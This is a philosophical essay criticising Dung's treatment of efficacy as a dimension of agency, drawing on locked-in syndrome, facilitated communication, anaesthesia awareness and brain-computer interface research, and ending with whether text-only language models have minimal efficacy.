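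The case for treating efficacy as a dimension of agency is weaker when we consider efficacy on its own. Dung cites Chan and colleagues to show that established usage connects the two, but they were characterising algorithms, not people. He says that observers can tell how much a system depends on others by watching it, but for a language model they first have to decide which tools count as part of the system. Efficacy does make an agency profile more informative, but so would a being's weight. The extra information has to be relevant to agency, and whether efficacy is relevant is in dispute.

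Efficacy has a better claim to an explanatory role because it helps explain why a system with a clever plan may achieve nothing if people refuse to carry it out. Efficacy doesn't have to be intrinsic to explain this. A regulator who wants to know whether people could stop a system by refusing to help it needs a score for the system as people use it, with its tools and permissions. Dung warns that a system without efficacy might find ways to gain some, which is easy to understand if efficacy depends partly on circumstances.

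Moral status is different, since Dung defines it in terms of the obligations we have to a being because of its intrinsic properties. On that definition, two copies of a model that differ only in their connections can't differ in moral status. This is consistent with his view, because the possible grounds he considers for moral status are goal-directedness, planning and acting for reasons, not efficacy.

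His defence is therefore reasonable on the pragmatic reading but weaker on the metaphysical one. It is useful to know how much petrol is in a car before a long journey, but this doesn't make petrol part of the car's nature. Efficacy may likewise be useful to know about simply because circumstances affect what agents achieve.

Even on the pragmatic reading, Dung has to compare his account with one that uses four dimensions and records the agent's circumstances separately. A regulator could write that a system plans well, starts nothing by itself and has access to a payment system. That description would be just as informative, without implying that the system becomes more of an agent when someone grants it access. However, it would be awkward to list a person's paralysis among her circumstances, alongside ropes and locked doors.

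A better division would limit a being's profile to the abilities it keeps from one situation to another, and list its tools, restraints and permissions separately. A healthy captive and a paralysed patient would then have different profiles even if neither could leave the room. Two copies of the same model would have the same profile even if engineers had connected them to different tools. To accept this division, Dung would have to give up his claim that a language model without tools lacks even minimal efficacy, or show that the tools are part of the agent.

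## Locked-in syndrome

Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome lack efficacy altogether. This claim makes it important that real patients differ in how much they can move, how they communicate and what equipment they have. Philosophers can leave out these differences by supposing that a stroke takes away a woman's movement and changes nothing else about her.

### What the paralysis leaves

A person with locked-in syndrome is awake and aware but can't speak, swallow, change her expression or move her limbs. According to Schiff's *Locked-In Syndrome*, the usual cause is a stroke in the pons, part of the brainstem. Nerve fibres that carry commands from the brain to the limbs, face and throat run through the front of the pons, so damage there blocks them. The system that keeps a person awake lies further back, and the centres for vertical eye movement lie higher up, so both are usually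 undamaged. StatPearls' *Locked-in Syndrome* cites a review of 139 cases, of which 105 had a vascular cause, typically a blocked or burst blood vessel. Injuries, tumours and infections can also cause the syndrome.

In the classical form, the patient can blink and move her eyes up and down. In the incomplete form, she has some further movement, often in a finger or toe. A patient's classification can change over time. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* (Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues, 2019) describes a man who had the classical form when he entered rehabilitation. Five and a half years after his stroke, he could walk a few steps with support, though he still needed help with all his daily care.

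The syndrome is rare. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports that Norway, with 5.5 million people, had 51 patients in 2021. But it can last for decades. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) cites figures that put ten-year survival at 83 per cent once a patient's condition is stable.

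Patients with locked-in syndrome don't pull away from pain or squeeze a hand when asked, so doctors can easily mistake them for unconscious. Schiff therefore advises doctors to ask every immobile patient to blink or look up. In a study that StatPearls summarises, diagnosis took about two months on average, and in over half the cases a relative was the first to notice that the patient could move deliberately.

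Dung's assumption that these patients score high on every other dimension is broadly right, but not for every patient. Voity and colleagues report that patients tend to recover their comprehension and short-term memory, while many have lasting trouble with problem solving, working memory and mental flexibility. *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation and eye tracker-assisted communication in locked-in syndrome* notes that the damage can also reach beyond the brainstem into the cortex. A patient with lasting cognitive problems may score lower on planning as well as efficacy, so paralysis alone wouldn't explain her loss of agency.

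### Blinks, letters and eye trackers

The simplest way to communicate is a code in which, for example, one blink means no and two mean yes. It needs no equipment, but the patient can only answer questions that other people think of asking.

To say anything else, the patient has to spell. In partner-assisted scanning, a helper recites or points to letters until the patient blinks, then writes down the chosen letter and starts again. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor who could move little except his left eyelid, dictated his memoir *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997) this way. Grouping the letters makes the method faster. If a board has 25 letters and the patient is equally likely to want any of them, a helper who goes through them one at a time takes 13 steps on average to reach the right letter. If the letters are in five rows of five, and the patient chooses a row and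 then a letter, the average is six.

Other patients look at letters on a transparent board while a helper on the far side works out which one they mean. An eye tracker makes this helper unnecessary. It follows the patient's gaze across a screen, and she selects a letter by resting her eyes on it or blinking. The computer can then speak the completed sentence aloud. Some patients use eye-controlled computers to talk to each other over the internet, according to Schiff.

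Rousseau and colleagues surveyed 67 patients through a French patient association in 2007. Of these, 77 per cent communicated mainly with a yes/no code and 58 per cent had a computer for communication. At least a third therefore had a computer but still relied mainly on another person to read their answers.

### Where Dung draws the line

Dung exempts paraplegics from his verdict and applies it to people who can move only their eyes. Only the classical form of locked-in syndrome fits that description. Someone with the incomplete form may be able to press a switch with one finger. A person with a high spinal cord injury may have no use of her arms or legs but still speak and move her face. There is no obvious point between paraplegia and the classical form at which efficacy ends.

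Even the exemption for paraplegics depends on how finely we measure efficacy. A paraplegic man may need help with stairs he used to climb alone. If every such loss lowers efficacy, he has less agency than before, because under Dung's comparison rule a small drop on one dimension is enough. Dung can avoid this result by using only his three broad levels, since the man still acts directly on the physical world. But a woman with incomplete locked-in syndrome who switches on her own lamp also acts directly on it, and it would be strange to put her on the same level as an athlete.

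Dung writes that even bacteria can move and affect the world without human intervention. If people with locked-in syndrome lack efficacy, they score lower on this dimension than bacteria do. But Dung also says that all living beings have at least minimal efficacy, so he can't consistently claim that these patients have none.

Even if patients are credited with a little efficacy, they might still rank below a bacterium. Dung defines efficacy by how much a being needs someone else, and a bacterium doesn't need anyone. But by that standard, a bacterium would also rank above a healthy adult, who needs other people to cut her hair or take out her appendix. It makes more sense to measure efficacy by the range of things a being can do unaided. A healthy adult then ranks far above a bacterium, and a patient with an eye-controlled computer probably does too.

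The comparison rule also ranks people against each other. Suppose twin sisters match on every dimension until one becomes locked in and loses only efficacy. The other twin now has strictly more agency, even if she spends her days watching television. This holds only while the twins match on every other dimension, so the rule doesn't imply that people with locked-in syndrome generally have less agency than other people.

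### Moving the eyes as an effect

One objection to Dung's verdict is that a patient who moves her eyes is already doing something without help. She can close her eyelid without anyone else deciding anything, and this keeps out bright light even when no nurse is watching. If a bacterium has efficacy because it swims, a person who can blink should have some too.

Dung could reply that efficacy concerns the surrounding world, and that an eyelid is part of the patient. But her blinks also affect other people. When she blinks to signal that she is in pain, her nurse comes to believe it without anyone else having to act. The nurse mediates only if the patient also wants a painkiller, which the nurse has to decide to fetch.

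A blink can also change what other people are allowed to do. Schiff holds that patients with locked-in syndrome should make their own health care decisions, since they can think and communicate. If a patient refuses an operation by blinking, her surgeon no longer has permission to operate, just as a king gives his subjects a new duty by signing a decree. The surgeon might still operate, but without her consent.

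Dung's best reply is that a patient can do very little in these ways. She can't scratch an itch or pull up a blanket, and she can't communicate by blinking until someone realises that her blinks are deliberate. The objection shows that Dung is wrong to say she lacks efficacy, but she has much less of it than before.

### Efficacy that depends on equipment

Equipment can restore some of what a patient has lost. In the French survey, 40 patients (61 per cent) could get around on their own in an electric wheelchair. Only 19 of all those surveyed had the incomplete form, so about half of these drivers must have been classified as having the classical form. Rousseau and colleagues don't explain how the patients steered, and some may have recovered movement since their diagnosis. A wheelchair is an instrument, but a patient who drives one across a room moves herself and a heavy machine without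 anyone else having to act.

New equipment can quickly increase what a locked-in person can do alone. *Comparison of eye tracking, electrooculography and an auditory brain-computer interface* (Käthner, Kübler and Halder, 2015) describes a man who had been locked in for six years because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. He could communicate with slow eye movements, but only if a partner was there to read them. Over four days, he gained control of an eye tracker, a system that records eye movements electrically, and a brain-computer interface that uses sound. The researchers tested only simple selections, which fall far short of conversation, but he could make them without a partner even though his paralysis hadn't changed.

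Someone has to lift the patient into the wheelchair, charge the battery and put the eye tracker in front of her, as a defender of Dung might point out in reply. But this help comes before she acts and doesn't determine what she will do. A pilot also depends on mechanics but is still the one who flies the plane.

A better reply is that Dung is describing what the syndrome does to a person, and that we should leave out whatever a machine adds. But a patient who could drive a suitable wheelchair as soon as someone gave her one is like the pianist without a piano. She cannot cross the room partly because her hospital or local authority will not pay for the wheelchair. Svernling and colleagues found that eye-tracking computers were expensive and not available to everyone. One of their participants was helping to test a system for steering a wheelchair by eye movement and expected money towards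 a wheelchair in return.

No single verdict on efficacy can therefore be right for all locked-in patients. A patient who can steer a wheelchair has more efficacy than one who lies in bed and communicates by a yes/no code, unless we count only narrow abilities. In that case, the second patient may have more efficacy than she appears to. Both have still lost a great deal. The four patients Svernling's team followed up all had electric wheelchairs, but they needed help around the clock.

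### Deciding without doing

The independent living movement raises a deeper objection by questioning whether people should have to do things unaided at all. It grew out of disability activism in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. One of its founders, Ed Roberts, was paralysed by polio and needed a ventilator. Disability theorists in this tradition hold that being independent means deciding what happens in your life, even if other people carry out your decisions. On this view, a woman who tells her assistant when to get her up, what to cook and where to take her is independent, and the assistant extends her agency just as a wheelchair does.

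People who need a great deal of help can have very different amounts of control, and more help doesn't in itself mean less independence. One participant in the Swedish study lived in a nursing home with staff available all 168 hours of the week. She was unhappy there because she couldn't live on her own terms, and she was eventually granted a flat of her own. Another lived at home with his family and had 248.5 hours of assistance a week, because he sometimes needed two people at once.

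The four participants' scores for autonomy indoors also spanned the whole scale, although all needed help day and night. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were so few participants and one could walk a few steps.

The French survey, which Rousseau's team repeated in 2013, provides a little more evidence. Patients' physical condition was not clearly related to how they rated their lives, but those who used a yes/no code gave lower ratings than those who didn't. We might expect this if being able to say what you want matters more than being able to do it. However, the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for suicidal thoughts. The survey also measured quality of life rather than agency, and only 39 of the original 67 patients replied the second time.

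Dung can agree with the movement that a woman with a good assistant runs her own life, and add that she still depends on the assistant, which is all a low efficacy score is supposed to record. But then no dimension of his profile records the control she does have. His autonomy dimension measures whether she starts her own behaviour and learns from the world, and she would do both just as much in a nursing home where the staff ignored her wishes. Two patients could have identical profiles even if one directed her assistants and the other had no say in when she got up.

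But the movement's argument applies only when the assistant does what the disabled person has decided, and this can be surprisingly hard to check.

### The Rom Houben case

Rom Houben, a Belgian man, survived a car accident, and for 23 years doctors believed he was in a vegetative state. In 2006 the neurologist Steven Laureys used brain imaging to diagnose locked-in syndrome instead. When the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported the case in 2009, Houben seemed to describe his experience in fluent sentences. A helper supported his hand while his finger typed on a keyboard, a method called facilitated communication. Video showed the finger typing rapidly while his eyes appeared to be closed.

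Laureys first said he had checked the method by showing Houben objects while the facilitator was out of the room. He later ran more tests with a different facilitator. Over several weeks, researchers showed Houben fifteen objects while the facilitator was out of the room, and he couldn't identify any of them through the keyboard. Laureys concluded that the earlier messages hadn't come from Houben.

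In the test, the facilitator doesn't know the answer, so if the right word appears, it must have come from the patient. In terms of empowerment, the text contained no detectable information about Houben's intentions. He may still have been fully aware while other people read the facilitator's sentences as his.

Facilitators are often sincere and don't realise that they are guiding the hand, so their mistakes are harder to notice than a tool's failure. Someone pushing a box with a stick can see that the box has stopped moving when the stick breaks, but text continues to appear after a facilitator takes over, and it may even become more eloquent. The facilitator has her own goals and beliefs, so she can produce a complete and plausible message without any contribution from the patient.

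Bauby's helper also stood between him and the page, but she relayed his words and didn't substitute her own. The difference lies in whether the message would have changed if the patient had wanted to say something else. Many helpers fall somewhere between these extremes:

| What the helper does | Who determines the message | How the patient can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Recites letters and writes down the ones the patient chooses | The patient | Letter by letter |
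| Guesses the rest of a word and asks if it is right | Both, but the patient can refuse the guess | Word by word |
| Answers several questions for the patient and asks at the end if the answers were correct | Mostly the helper | With one yes or no |
| Guides the patient's hand to the keys | The helper, if the patient isn't directing the movement | Not through the keyboard |

Researchers face the same problem when they study these patients. In Svernling and colleagues' interviews, relatives or assistants gave some of the answers themselves and relayed others from the participants, who confirmed at the end that the information was correct. That confirmation helps, but a single yes carries at most one bit of information, which isn't much for checking a whole interview. Rousseau's team didn't record whether patients or caregivers had completed the questionnaires, and they acknowledge that this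 could make their estimates inaccurate.

An assistant can extend a patient's agency only if the patient can point out the assistant's mistakes. To do this, the patient needs a signal that she can produce without the assistant's help. A blink is enough, since she can use it to reject a letter, a word or a cup of tea. Without such a signal, even a devoted assistant has to guess, and nobody can check which guesses are right.

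### How much of the verdict survives

Directness matters in locked-in syndrome in a way that the independent living argument leaves out. A patient who can blink reliably may direct a household, write a book or refuse an operation, so a small amount of direct efficacy can support a very large reach. Losing her last reliable signal would be much worse for her agency than losing the use of one more finger, although either loss might look minor on a list of movements.

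Dung is therefore right that locked-in syndrome reduces efficacy, usually by a great deal. If efficacy is a dimension of agency, the patient also has less agency than before. But Dung should say that her efficacy is low, not that she has none, and treat the difference between her and a paraplegic as one of degree. He also needs to say what equipment he is assuming, because a wheelchair can change what a patient does unaided even if her body stays the same.

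His stronger claim fits best when a patient has also lost eye movement, unless a machine can detect a usable signal in her brain activity.

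## Total paralysis and brain-computer interfaces

A person who has lost even her eye movements can't tell anyone what she wants. If she still has wants and plans, she is the clearest real example of an agent without efficacy. But after years of trying to do things and never succeeding, she might stop trying, and might eventually stop forming intentions at all. If so, efficacy and intention would still be separate concepts, but nobody could keep forming intentions long after losing efficacy.

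Temporary paralysis can show whether intention survives for a few minutes when it has no effect, but finding out whether it lasts requires studying patients who have been paralysed for months or years.

### One working hand

Before many operations, anaesthetists give drugs that make the patient unconscious and another that paralyses her muscles. If she stays awake, she can't move to show it. The isolated forearm technique lets her respond with one hand. As *General Anesthesia* explains, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm before giving the paralysing drug, so the drug doesn't reach the forearm. The anaesthetist then asks her to squeeze with that hand.

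Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, used the technique on 338 patients aged 18 to 40 shortly after a breathing tube was inserted, and 37 (11 per cent) responded. Patients who received anaesthetic continuously until the anaesthetist began to insert the tube were less likely to respond, so light anaesthesia may explain some cases.

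A moving hand doesn't prove that the patient understood anything, so the researchers also read out nonsense statements. Thirteen patients responded to the command and not to the nonsense, while four did the opposite. That difference is barely statistically significant, and some of the squeezes may have been reactions to a voice. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022) provides better evidence of understanding. It reports that nearly half of those who responded to commands also responded to confirm they were in pain. None of the patients remembered the commands after surgery.

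Without the cuff, such a patient would presumably still understand the request and try to squeeze, but nothing would move. This is closer to a pure loss of efficacy than a stroke is, because the muscle-blocking drug acts where the nerves meet the muscles, not in the brain. The anaesthetic does affect her brain, and she probably plans and weighs reasons much less well than usual. Squeezing on request also shows little initiative. But she can apparently still intend to do something while almost all of her body is paralysed.

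### Following commands in a scanner

Some people with severe brain injuries can follow commands even though nobody at the bedside sees a response. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the best-known case, which Adrian Owen and colleagues published in 2006. A 23-year-old woman had been in a vegetative state for five months after a head injury. The researchers put her in a functional MRI scanner, which detects changes in blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each task produced a different pattern of brain activity, similar to that of healthy volunteers.

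These tests require the brain activity to continue, which counts against the possibility that the word "tennis" triggers it automatically, as a loud noise makes people blink. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) note in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* that a patient has to engage with the task for minutes, which probably takes memory, attention and persistence as well as an understanding of the words.

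Bodien's team collected results from 353 adults tested at six centres with functional MRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp) or both. At the bedside, 241 gave no observable response to commands, but 60 of these (25 per cent) followed commands in at least one of the brain tests. Just over half of the 60 already showed some other sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Based on the published percentages, about one in five patients whose bedside diagnosis was coma or a vegetative state followed commands in a brain test.

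These rates may not apply to patients elsewhere, because the centres recruited people differently and set different tasks, and their rates ranged from 2 to 45 per cent. The brain tests also miss many people who can follow commands. Of the 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38 per cent) did so in the brain tests, so a patient who fails them may still be able to understand and intend.

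The patients who succeeded were acting for a reason, namely that someone had asked them to. Imagining a game of tennis is a mental action, like multiplying 17 by 6 in one's head, and it has no effect on the surroundings until a machine records it. Most of these patients had gone a long time without managing any visible response to people. Half had been injured more than 10.7 months before the tests. But they weren't completely paralysed, and brain damage may have affected much more than their efficacy, so they are an imperfect test of what paralysis does to intention.

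### The extinction hypothesis

Complete paralysis with a working mind occurs mainly in the last stages of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). A patient on a ventilator may first become locked in and then lose her eye movements too. *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* (Birbaumer, 2024) describes people who lie on their backs in this state for years, usually with their eyes closed, but can still hear and feel touch.

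In the psychology of learning, extinction means that a learned response fades when it no longer brings a reward. For example, a rat trained to press a lever for food gradually presses it less once the food stops. Kübler and Birbaumer (2008), in *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, asked whether goal-directed thinking might fade in the same way when a patient's intentions stop having consequences.

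Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024) set out the reasoning in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*. Normally, something prompts a person to act, and she compares the effect of her action with the one she expected, then adjusts her next attempt. A completely paralysed person never gets an effect to compare, so nothing reinforces her planning. Over a long period she would stop planning responses and eventually stop having goal-directed ideas. This reasoning is based on an old theory that thoughts are consequences of movements, so that someone who never moves gradually loses the material for thinking about action.

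Kübler and Birbaumer analysed 35 patients, 29 with ALS and six with other severe neurological diseases, who had trained with a brain-computer interface. Most learned to raise or lower slow electrical potentials in the brain. More severely paralysed patients did worse, but this was due to the seven in the complete locked-in state, none of whom regained even yes/no communication. Among the other 28, performance was unrelated to the degree of paralysis.

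The hypothesis predicts this pattern if a small amount of efficacy preserves intention and a total loss destroys it. Birbaumer, Piccione and colleagues (2012), in *Ideomotor silence*, later made a similar case from patients with ALS and rats paralysed with curare, though they called part of their argument speculation.

### Other reasons for the seven failures

Seven patients are very few, and the usual criterion for the complete locked-in state doesn't establish that they could all think clearly. It requires only that a patient has no means of communication, so it includes both people who can think clearly but can't send a signal and people whose disease has left them with nothing to communicate. ALS sometimes damages the frontal and temporal lobes, so some of the seven may have lost cognitive abilities for reasons unrelated to whether their intentions had consequences.

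A patient with intact intentions might also fail for more ordinary reasons. She may be asleep during the test, since sleep patterns are often abnormal at this stage and her eyes are closed. Her corneas dry out because she can't blink, which makes it hard to use feedback on a screen. The disease may have changed the neurons the interface depends on. These problems all worsen as the disease advances, so they would produce much the same results as extinction.

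The comparison with the rat is also of limited help, because extinction removes a response, while the hypothesis is about losing goals and ideas. A rat that stops pressing the lever is still hungry, and it soon starts again if the food returns. Even in complete paralysis, some intentions still have consequences. A paralyzed woman can work out a sum, and she may remember her sister's telephone number if she tries. She would probably give up trying to lift her arm long before she gave up thinking about anything on purpose.

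A person can sometimes affect her own body without using her muscles. James, for example, described a man who could make himself sweat. In 2006, Birbaumer and two colleagues tried to use this ability for communication. They asked a patient to imagine the taste of lemon or milk and measured the acidity of the patient's saliva.

### A retracted study and two single patients

In 2017, Chaudhary, Birbaumer and others reported in *PLOS Biology* that four completely locked-in patients could answer yes/no questions, which seemed to prove the pessimists wrong. A cap measured blood flow in their brains with infrared light, and a computer classified the answers correctly about 70 per cent of the time. Even at face value this is a weak signal, since an answer with that accuracy carries only 0.12 bits of information.

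Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the same university, reanalysed the data and found no evidence that the patients had communicated. The German Research Foundation then investigated and found scientific misconduct, including incomplete recordings of the sessions and false statements about the data. *PLOS Biology* retracted the article in 2019, although Birbaumer and Chaudhary stood by their results.

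Birbaumer still describes a woman who lost all communication in 2010. He says her answers became reliable, with the same infrared method, after his team met her in 2012. If he is right, her intentions had survived at least two years of complete paralysis. But the case comes from the same group and the same technique, so it needs independent confirmation. *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients* cites a more recent meta-analysis suggesting that the performance of completely locked-in patients was indistinguishable from chance.

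There is better evidence that patients can keep control of an interface after becoming completely locked in if they learn to use it beforehand. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* followed three patients with late-stage ALS for 27 months. They operated an interface by attending to flickering green and blue lights, with a median accuracy of 83.3 per cent. One became completely locked in during the study but continued to use the system accurately and answered yes/no questions with it.

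Supporters of the extinction hypothesis had allowed for this. Someone who learned to use an interface before the paralysis became complete might keep the skill, they thought, because her intentions would never stop having effects. Silvoni and colleagues say the hypothesis would be refuted if even one patient learned to communicate through an interface only after becoming completely locked in.

### The man who spelled

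Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, describe a candidate, a man born in 1985 who learned in 2015 that he had ALS. He used an eye tracker until 2017, when he could no longer hold his gaze steady. His family then read his eye movements by sight, and later he spelled with a system that recorded the movements electrically. He expected to lose these movements too, and used them to agree to brain surgery while he still could. He last used the eye-movement system successfully in February 2019.

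In March, surgeons placed two arrays of 64 electrodes each in the parts of his brain that plan and control movement. For nearly three months, the researchers asked him to use his old eye-movement strategy, or to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue or feet, but found no consistent response they could use.

On day 86 the researchers tried a different method, turning the firing rate of a few neurons into a tone that rose when the neurons fired faster and fell when they slowed down. The man had to match a high or low target tone. He could change the tone on the first attempt and first matched a target on day 98. A high tone then meant "yes" and a low tone "no". A synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he accepted or rejected each. From day 106 he could spell whatever he liked.

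Over about a year he matched the target in 86.6 per cent of the training trials that came just before spelling, or about 0.43 bits for each yes/no choice. Each letter requires several such choices, so errors accumulate. If a letter took six choices, at that accuracy he would get all six right only 42 per cent of the time, so it is not surprising that he produced intelligible text on only 44 of the 107 days on which he tried to spell. On those days he averaged 1.08 characters a minute, so a short request could take a quarter of an hour.

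He asked for his head to be raised when visitors came, for socks but no shirt at night, and for goulash soup through his feeding tube. He wanted to hear an album by the band Tool and watch a film with his four-year-old son. On day 462 he wrote that his greatest wish was to have a new bed and to come along to a barbecue the next day.

The retraction is a reason for caution, because Chaudhary and Birbaumer also worked on this study. Three of its authors judged which messages were intelligible, and nobody has repeated the study with another completely locked-in patient. However, the team included researchers from outside the earlier project. Also, with about 30 options for each selection, chance would almost never produce a request for a blender to make soup with meat. Rom Houben's helper could have supplied such a sentence, but here the text depended on recorded neural activity.

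It is less clear that the man was completely paralysed. When the researchers reanalysed recordings of his eyes, they found small differences between "yes" and "no" that showed up only over tens of attempts. His eye muscles may have been responding very slightly, though not reliably enough for anyone to use. This doesn't help the extinction hypothesis much, since movements that nobody can reliably detect don't bring a person what he wants.

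The original hypothesis is false by the test that Silvoni and colleagues propose. They now want to reformulate it, and they point out that the patient had been completely locked in for only about four months before the tones first worked. He also already knew the layout of the letters from his previous system and had a great deal of support from his family. The original hypothesis did not specify how long extinction takes, so it is easy to defend by assuming a longer period. But the evidence for a longer period is still mostly the failure of seven patients, which may have had other causes.

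At least one person thus still had intentions months after losing all useful movement. It is not known whether intention would last ten years in someone who has never had an interface. If efficacy affects intention, it appears to do so slowly, and the effect may depend on what other people do for the patient.

### An ability he had to learn

The pianist on the train already knows how to play and only needs a piano. If the implanted man had been like her, he should have been able to spell as soon as the electrodes were in place. Instead he had to learn a new skill, and asking him to do what had worked before did not help. During those first months he lacked an ability as well as an opportunity, though he could evidently still learn, and Dung counts the ability to learn towards autonomy.

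Other implants fit the piano comparison much better. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a man in his forties with ALS whose speech was very hard to understand. Surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in an area of his brain that controls speech. When he tried to talk, software turned the activity there into words on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice spoke them. On the first day, after 30 minutes of practice sentences, the system got 99.6 per cent of words right with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, the vocabulary rose to 125,000 words and accuracy fell to 90.2 per cent. With more training, accuracy reached 97.5 per cent and was still there more than eight months after the operation.

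| Method | User | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracker | People with ALS copying text | More than 23 characters a minute | About 1% |
| Implant with tones | A completely locked-in man | 1.08 characters a minute when intelligible | About 13% of yes/no choices in training |
| Speech implant | A man with ALS who could still move his eyes and neck | About 32 words a minute in conversation | 2.5% of words |

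The fastest of these users had the most movement left, so a completely locked-in patient may not do as well with the same equipment. Chaudhary and colleagues think their patient communicated slowly mainly because he had to listen to the options, which takes longer than seeing them. But they also found very few neurons that he could control, and they don't know whether the disease, the long immobility or the electrodes were responsible.

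Researchers have since tried to decode words that the user doesn't attempt to say. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* that people with severe paralysis and brain implants could produce sentences by imagining speech. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got between 26 and 54 per cent of the words wrong, depending on the person. Systems that decode attempted speech are much more accurate, but imagined speech would be a less tiring way to communicate if its accuracy improved.

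Reliable home use matters as much as speed. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a person with late-stage ALS who used an implant independently at home for around seven years. The man who spelled with tones couldn't start a session himself. He could spell only when the researchers held one, usually on a few days every two weeks. On day 461 he asked them why they couldn't leave the system on.

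### Is the decoder someone else?

Birbaumer uses the word "mediation" for what muscles do. The brain ordinarily controls the environment through the motor system, which an interface bypasses. On this description, a paralysed man who spells through an implant acts more directly than a healthy man who types. In Dung's sense, however, neither acts through a mediator unless another agent has to do something.

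The decoder for the tones is an instrument by any standard. It measures how fast a few neurons fire and registers a "yes" or a "no" when the rate stays past a threshold for long enough. The researchers had to select the neurons and reset the thresholds during the day, but they used target tones for this, not his messages.

A speech decoder has more influence on the result. The recorded activity is noisy and often fits several words, so the software also uses data on which words usually go together. Suppose a woman tries to say "I want to see my lawyer" and the screen shows "I want to see my daughter". Nobody decided to change her message, but the words on the screen depend partly on what people commonly say.

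Such software can't decide whether to comply with her, so it isn't a go-between like the assistant who opens a window. But a decoder that corrects and completes sentences makes some of the adjustments that produce the effect, as the assistant does. The woman is still the main source of the message if the software only resolves small ambiguities, but she has much less control if it supplies most of the words.

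If the software offers her eight complete sentences and she chooses one, her choice carries at most three bits, even if the sentence has forty letters. Nothing is lost if that sentence is exactly what she wanted to say. But if she picks it because it is the least bad of the eight, the software has partly determined what she says, so she needs a way to reject all of them and spell out her own.

Users may reasonably accept some of this mediation in return for speed. On day 183, the completely locked-in man spelled out a request for the researchers to turn on word recognition. But his uncorrected text let readers see how unreliable the signal was. When he asked for his head to be straight, the message came out as "kop?f immerlqz gerad", which anyone who knows German can understand despite the errors. Software that corrected the text would hide those errors. With a bad enough signal, it could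 produce fluent sentences that he had little part in writing, as the facilitator did for Houben.

People often have words in mind that they don't want anyone to hear, and a decoder of imagined speech could also display those. The person would then have caused an effect without another agent's help, but it wouldn't count towards her efficacy because it didn't result from anything she was trying to do. To address this, Kunz's team tested a system that starts decoding only after the user imagines an unusual phrase, so that displaying the words is something she chooses to do.

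The man's text was a direct effect of his brain activity, but somebody still had to find the socks and heat the soup. A decoder can also produce physical effects without a helper. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* describes a man with paralysed arms and legs whose implant detects the hand movement he intends. A stimulator then activates his forearm muscles to move his hand.

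The law sometimes has to decide whether such an effect is the patient's own act. Some assisted-suicide laws require the person to take the final step herself. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* (Poppe and Elger, 2023) discusses whether a competent person in the complete locked-in state could meet this requirement through an interface. Directness alone isn't enough, because a decoder that gets 13 per cent of yes/no choices wrong can act without another person and still do the opposite of what the patient wants. Repeating the question would help, but the same error may occur each time if she is drowsy or the thresholds are badly set.

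### Feeling in control

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling an action and its results. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much control they felt or when an action seemed to happen. Brain-computer interfaces are useful for studying it because an experimenter can show a person a result that differs from the command decoded from her brain activity.

In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (2021), Caspar, De Beir and colleagues had participants move a robotic hand by imagining movements while an EEG recorded their brain activity. Participants felt less agency when they had less control over the hand, but the absence of ordinary bodily sensations from the movement didn't appear to matter. People can apparently feel that they are acting without using any muscles.

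The man with the implant, whose hand is moved by stimulation, also rated his sense of agency. In earlier experiments with him, activity in the part of his brain that controls movement varied both with whether the feedback matched his intention and with how much agency he reported. The more recent analysis links his ratings to brain rhythms before the movement begins. Because he was the only participant, the researchers repeated a modified version of the experiment with healthy people, using EEG.

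These results suggest that the sense of agency depends on a match between intention and outcome. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015), participants generally felt less in control when the display departed from what their brain activity had commanded. But if the departure corrected a poorly controlled action, their sense of agency could stay high. They saw the result they wanted and felt they had produced it, even though the system had improved it.

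Landry's patient made a similar mistake when he supposed that his arm had moved while Landry was holding it still. A decoder that quietly fixes errors may therefore make its user feel more in control without giving her more control. Her impression still matters to her, but it can't replace a test. The researchers could ask her to spell a sentence that software would be unlikely to guess, such as "the blue soup is late for school". If the sentence appears as assigned, most of the control is hers, but if it keeps turning into something more sensible, the software is contributing more than she may realise.

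## Whether text-only language models have minimal efficacy

A brain-computer interface often produces only text, and someone else has to read it before a paralysed person gets his socks or his soup. A language model without tools also produces only text. Dung's argument that it lacks even minimal efficacy needs four premises:

1. A language model without tools outputs only text.
2. Text changes the world only if someone acts on it.
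3. An effect that depends on someone else's decision to act is mediated.
4. A being has efficacy only if some of its effects are unmediated.

If all four claims are true, the model has no efficacy. But the first depends on what we count as the model, and the second leaves out the effects of text on its readers.

### Advice and commands

Suppose a model writes a line of code that deletes a company's old invoices. If the line appears in a chat window, it is advice that an employee can run, correct or ignore. But if the model's output goes to a program that executes whatever it receives, the same line deletes the invoices.

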